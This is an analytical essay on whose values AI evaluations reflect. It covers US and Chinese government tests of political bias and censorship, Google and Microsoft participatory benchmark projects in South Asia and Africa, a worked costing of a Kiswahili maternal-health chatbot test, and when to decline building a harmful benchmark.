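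NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gave another Chinese model a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. It used more questions than the earlier test, so the results aren't comparable. The score is the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST presents it as a measure of censorship, but a model that refused every question about the Tiananmen Square killings could score as uncensored, because refusing to answer is different from agreeing with propaganda. Refusals may be common. *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (IANS, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts.

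Private testers have found mixed results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which one Chinese model answered plainly that China violates human rights. The test counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official narratives, favours government authority, or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Stating that perspective openly is useful, but the definition does not mention truth, so a model could apparently score as pro-China for correctly saying that extreme poverty in China has fallen. CAISI's test of DeepSeek was better in this respect because it counted only inaccurate or misleading narratives. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four models, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

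The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the DeepSeek evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. According to NIST, CAISI's official duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. This helps explain why the published results cover Beijing's narratives and not Washington's, but it doesn't make the figures wrong, since a false statement about Tiananmen Square is false whoever counts it. What CAISI chooses to cover can also change. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model's abilities, security and safeguards, but has no section on party narratives.

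### China's list of forbidden content

China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews. A 2024 standard from the country's cybersecurity standards committee turns this into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. One group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, and another covers discrimination based on traits such as ethnicity, sex and age. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

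| Rule | What it asks for | Who does most of the testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider | None in the Act |
| US guidance on federal purchases | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | The vendor | None |
| China's 2024 security standard | Avoidance of 31 listed risks | The provider or an assessor it hires | At least 95% refusals on forbidden questions, at most 5% on permitted ones |

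The Chinese standard does several things that critics of Western benchmarks have asked for. It lists the harms it covers, including discrimination, reflects local law and penalises models that refuse too much. The obvious objection is that the state decides which political opinions count as harm, and people in China can't safely campaign against its choices.

### A question any side can ask

These rules are good evidence that tests can carry political values, because the American and Chinese governments say which values they want. They also show that anyone can ask whose values a test reflects. Trump asks this about American developers in his order, and CAISI asks it about the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese officials could ask it about American benchmarks and cite much of the research the decolonial critics cite.

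Deshmukh calls for "evaluation sovereignty", in which a country's own institutions design and check tests that fit its languages, laws and priorities. This would help Kenya, which depended on Singapore's platform in the joint tests. But a government's control over a test is different from control by the people the test affects. China already has evaluation sovereignty, and it does nothing for a Uyghur user when the model refuses to answer their questions about detention camps.

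Branford and Kraft run into the same difficulty. They want evaluators to accept that standards of right and wrong behaviour for AI are local and temporary, and a Chinese regulator could agree. They also want people to be able to dissent and contest decisions, which the regulator could not accept. Only this second demand gives them grounds to object to China's standard, and it depends on a view about how governments should treat people. They cannot get that view from asking who holds power.

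Americans can dispute their government's tests. The General Services Administration received more than 75 comments on its draft clause in the summer of 2026 and changed several parts of it. The critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Agency staff who use the chatbots have a narrower channel. Vought's guidance requires agencies to let them report answers that violate the two principles, but it guarantees no similar channel for reporting that a chatbot writes poor Spanish.

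## Evaluations designed in answer to the critics

A government chatbot that writes poor Spanish does little harm to a clerk who can ask a colleague, but it can do a lot of harm to someone who misreads the answer and misses a deadline for food aid. Testing the chatbot alone can't distinguish these two cases. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have worked on evaluations that could, and others have tried to change who writes the questions and the rules.

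### Three layers of safety testing

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed testing at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one, William Isaac, had co-written the 2020 decolonial paper.

They use misinformation as an example. A capability test measures how often a system makes false statements. A test of human interaction measures whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as machine-made. Tests of systemic impact measure effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in the news. These effects depend partly on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

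The idea comes from safety engineering. Inspectors used to test each part of a plant separately and assume the plant was safe if every part was, but accidents in complex systems often come from how people and machines interact.

The outer layers cover some of the harms that critics said nobody tested for. Interviews with people who label data can show how the work affects them, and economic studies can show which countries use AI and who profits from it. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that evaluation is never neutral. Even so, a company could test at all three layers without asking any outsider what counts as harm.

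Few evaluators worked this way in 2023. The team collected every safety evaluation it knew of up to October that year and found that most tested capabilities. It found 83 evaluations of how systems represent or demean groups of people, but 17% of these were about gender and occupation, and few looked at disability, religion or social class. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) also describes this "context gap".

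Developers still seemed to make limited use of the outer layers in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Reuel and colleagues did not survey tests of effects on people or society, but they found that developers gave little detail even about tests of the models themselves, which are easier to run. Among the 16 developers they highlight, Google had the highest average score for detail, at only 1.30 out of 3.

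*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most safety tests score single replies, and that tests with longer conversations usually assume a malicious user. It also notes a small but growing number of studies that use records of real chatbot conversations.

### Simulated users

Testing with real people is slow, so some researchers simulate them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to play teenagers and adults in six-turn conversations with ten leading models, and another to judge the results on 809 measures. For example, guiding a student towards a solution counts as good for the student, and doing the homework without explaining it counts as harmful.

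Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. Most of the human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

The simulated users put pressure on the models, so these rates don't describe everyday use. No one measured effects on people, either. A simulated teenager can't become dependent on a chatbot, so ImpactBench measures model behaviour that other research has linked to harm. Simulating the users makes the test easy to repeat on every new model, but it leaves most of the human interaction layer untested.

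Anyone can propose a new measure for ImpactBench, including communities that AI affects. But each proposal needs a justification, such as a peer-reviewed paper or research findings, and a community such as a patients' group may have neither.

### What a picture of Lahore should show

Testing with people can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, worked with 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Working alone, each participant wrote prompts for pictures of their own culture, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results. They then met in groups for four-hour workshops. The researchers, all at Google, deliberately did not define a "good" representation.

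The name comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description explains what the wink meant. (Thick concepts, such as toxicity, are a different idea.) Participants judged the pictures in five ways:

| What they judged | An example |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
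| Specificity | A sari came from one region of India and not another |
| Coherence | A Sinhalese New Year scene had Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns |
| Connotation | All the men in pictures of Pakistan had beards |

A standard accuracy score would detect the misshapen tower but probably not the problem with the beards, because many Pakistani men have beards and any single picture could be accurate. The fault appears only across the whole set of pictures, and it matters because it repeats a Western stereotype.

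A common measure of diversity might give the wrong image a high score. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said that adding women in hijabs showed only the majority. Diversity there would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim.

Qadri and colleagues did not run a standard test on the same pictures, so nobody knows how many faults it would have missed. Software could easily measure some of the faults once someone had pointed them out, for example by counting beards. Others would be hard to measure, because participants sometimes could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe". The workshops therefore work best for finding out what to test, alongside ordinary tests that cover more pictures.

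### Rules from focus groups

A designer also needs rules for judging answers, and these usually come from companies. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried to get them from historically marginalised groups in the United States. The team, also at Google DeepMind, included Isaac and Shakir Mohamed.

The researchers recruited 44 people for eight online focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Experts on abuse against each group listed typical themes, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. Participants rated a selection of the conversations for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, which outside experts checked against what participants had said.

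In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot replies that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". The answer contains no slur or dangerous instruction, so it would pass many safety tests. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying.

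Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with the rules developers had published for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). The table shows how often each kind of rule appeared.

| Kind of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
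| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The participants seem to have wanted fair, useful answers more than the developers did, and worried less about harm. But the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations to avoid upsetting people, and every conversation was about prejudice. Participants who never saw a chatbot explain how to build a weapon had little reason to ask for a rule against it. This could also explain the lack of rules about privacy.

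Participants received $150 each, $6,600 in total, excluding the cost of the moderator, the experts and the researchers' time. That is a small sum for a large company. Bergman and colleagues say it is not yet known whether rules like these reduce harm more than developers' own rules do.

### A health benchmark from India

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) went further in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* and had future users write the test questions. Their project, Samiksha, evaluated health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025. It brought together Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to help govern AI, and Karya, which offers digital work to people with few opportunities.

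The team interviewed five Indian civil-society health organisations about what people ask chatbots and what could go wrong. Karya then hired 15 speakers of the three languages, who wrote questions from their own lives and concerns, often involving stigma, family conflict or a lack of local services. The speakers also rated three language models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, using criteria the organisations had helped write.

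AI judges also rated the answers. Their scores were very stable but bunched together, while human raters' scores varied more and were more sensitive to wording, missing information and small factual differences. A wider spread isn't always better, since it can also come from disagreement among raters. The project chose its human raters for their knowledge of language and culture, and raters chosen this way can miss medical errors such as a wrong dose.

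Workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each answer they rated. At those rates, writing or adapting 1,000 questions and rating three models' answers once each would cost 70,000 rupees, or about $800, plus the cost of interviews and staff.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) is broader, with six benchmarks and 16 languages. It includes caste as a category of bias, and it distinguishes between helping someone enrol in Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and helping someone fool its checks.

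### A test of health advice in Kiswahili

Suppose a Kenyan charity needs to choose a model for a chatbot that will answer pregnant women's and new mothers' health questions in Kiswahili. The critics' arguments affect every stage of testing the candidate models.

Evaluations usually test for wrong medical facts. Mothers and midwives might worry more about advice that delays a trip to the clinic, or a message that reveals a woman's HIV status to a husband who shares her phone. Learning their concerns takes perhaps a month of interviews, and no existing leaderboard has a score to compare with the result.

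By default, a good answer would be one that matches a doctor's. But advice to take a feverish baby to a paediatrician today, though medically sound, is of little use to a mother who lives a day's journey from the nearest one. The charity could define a good answer as one that is correct and that the mother can act on. It would then need two scores, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

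Translating an American medical exam by machine is the quickest way to get questions and costs almost nothing, but local people can write them instead. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes one project that took this second approach, run by Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda. It collected 8,091 questions in seven languages, including Kiswahili, from 155 experts in five African countries. Its health experts included nurses, midwives and doctors.

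Those experts were trying to provoke unsafe answers, whereas the charity also needs ordinary questions. Nurses can supply the ones they hear every week, and mothers can add those they were too embarrassed to ask a nurse. To keep some of its results comparable, the charity could include 100 translated exam questions and report the scores on them separately.

An AI judge could rate all the answers within an hour for a few dollars, but Samiksha's results suggest that it would miss some differences that people notice. The charity could instead have two clinicians judge whether each answer is correct and three mothers judge whether they could follow it. If everyone earns $10 an hour, 600 questions would cost:

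| Task | Time for each | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions (once) | 15 minutes | 150 | $1,500 |
| Clinicians' ratings (for each model) | 5 minutes | 100 | $1,000 |
| Mothers' ratings (for each model) | 3 minutes | 90 | $900 |

Testing one model therefore costs more than writing the questions, and testing ten costs $19,000. The charity could save money by having an AI judge rate every answer and people check only the emergencies and a random sample of the rest.

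A plain average of the scores would let good advice about diet make up for telling a woman who is bleeding to wait until Monday. The charity could instead reject any model that fails an emergency question. But a model that gets 60 out of 60 right could still have a true failure rate of almost 5%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, the charity would need about 300 emergency questions, or half the test. It would also lose the single number that makes a ranking easy to read.

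The developer or a foreign university would normally run the test. If a Kenyan hospital ran it instead, it could repeat the test without waiting for anyone else, which Kenya could not do in the international joint tests. Sending 600 questions to a commercial model costs only a few dollars. The hospital would spend more on permanent staff and on negotiating a contract that stops the developer from cutting off access after a bad result. The developer could see the questions, so the contract should also forbid training on them, and the hospital should replace some each year.

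Most benchmarks come with few limits on how people may use the scores. The charity could publish its results on condition that nobody uses them to advertise a model for diagnosis or to justify closing a clinic. Such conditions are hard to enforce and would probably deter some developers whose models the charity wants to compare.

Even with these changes, the test would not show whether the chatbot improves anyone's health. Aspen Digital, which is planning benchmarks on food security, describes a similar problem with development targets. Many countries raised school enrolment to meet a global goal, but even before the pandemic more than half of ten-year-olds in poorer countries couldn't read a simple text. To test the outer layers, the charity could offer the chatbot at some clinics and not others, then compare how soon women sought care. That could take a year, and the developer might have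 replaced the model by then.

### When to build no test

The charity's test helps patients because the chatbot's mistakes harm them. But an accurate system can also harm people, as Nabil Hassein argued about police use of facial recognition. In that case, a designer can decline to build a test for it.

Suppose an insurer asks the same charity for a benchmark that measures how well AI can infer from Kiswahili messages whether a customer has HIV. Of its 10,000 customers, 300 have the virus. The insurer's current model identifies 150 of them and wrongly flags 500 other people. With a good benchmark to guide development, the next model identifies 270 and wrongly flags 100. Any sensible accuracy score would rise, but 120 more people with HIV would lose their privacy and perhaps their cover.

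Refusing also does harm if the insurer is going to use the model anyway, because the benchmark would spare 400 people a false flag. Refusal makes most sense when it could stop or seriously delay the project, which is more likely in Kiswahili than in English. An American insurer could find another supplier within a week, while a Kenyan one might depend on the few organisations that have suitable messages and people to label them.

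The charity could also investigate the insurer's model once, publish how many people it exposes and keep the test questions secret. Regulators would then have evidence of the harm, and the insurer would have no score to improve. But this isn't entirely safe, because a report that describes the model's mistakes can help the insurer correct them.

### How well the objections hold up

The usual objection to these methods is that the studies are small and hard to repeat. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) lists cost, replicability and unrepresentative participants as concerns about tests that involve people. The studies here are small, with 37, 44 and 15 participants.

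There is good evidence, though, that others can repeat the procedure on a larger scale. *UPDESH* (2025), which presents a set of training data for Indian languages, followed Samiksha's method to collect 4,399 questions in 11 languages on health, education, finance and law, then used them in 91,982 comparisons between models.

Repeating Bergman and colleagues' procedure with another 44 Americans might produce a different set of rules, and they acknowledge that the exact views could vary. It is also hard to keep a test going for years, because most of these projects end when the researchers publish. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and drug development to argue that evaluation needs permanent institutions and measures that improve over time. Aspen Digital suggests that development banks could pay for benchmarks through pooled funds,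 as they do for renewable energy.

Communities disagree internally, as the workshops showed. In Pakistan, one participant wanted pictures of women in traditional dress because most women in the bazaar wear it, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman in modern clothes. Participants also discussed whether a picture of their city should include its electricity poles and stray cats. People from different regions were surprised by how others celebrated Nauroz, the new year, which in Skardu involves a contest with eggs.

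The differences between the focus groups are weaker evidence because the counts are small. Impartiality accounted for five of the 21 rules from the Latino groups (24%) and three of those from the women's groups (14%).

This objection applies at least as strongly to ordinary benchmarks, where a majority vote hides the disagreement. A workshop can record both views about the women's clothes, and a designer can then ask for a varied set of pictures instead of one correct picture. But recording the disagreement doesn't settle it when a designer has to choose a single rule, such as whether a chatbot may discuss abortion with a 15-year-old.

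The representatives may also not have been typical of the people they stood for. Samiksha's 15 workers were aged 19 to 36, 14 had been to university, and all regularly used chatbots. They may not have thought of the health questions that older people and people who can't read would ask. The civil-society organisations could fill some of the gaps, but four of the five already ran their own chatbots and may have been more enthusiastic about the technology than their patients.

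Without a comparison with a broader sample, we can't tell whether these differences changed the results. Imperfect local raters may still be better than outsiders. Hamna and colleagues cite a study by Hall and others in which people from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped pictures of it as representative.

The last objection is that companies can absorb the results without giving up control. Researchers from Google or Microsoft took part in the workshops, the focus groups, Samiksha and the African project. Participants in the focus groups did not propose the rules or control how the researchers used them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that experts may sometimes need to overrule a community, for example to protect human rights. The focus groups thus look a lot like an example of Png's paradox of participation.

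It is harder to show that the companies gained much from this or that participants lost by it. If a company uses Samiksha's questions to improve its model's Malayalam, Malayalam speakers benefit even though they don't control the company. They would be in a stronger position if the civil-society organisations owned the questions and could stop a company from using them. Amplify gave its experts authorship credit for the data, which is more recognition than most raters get, but the experts still can't stop anyone from using it.
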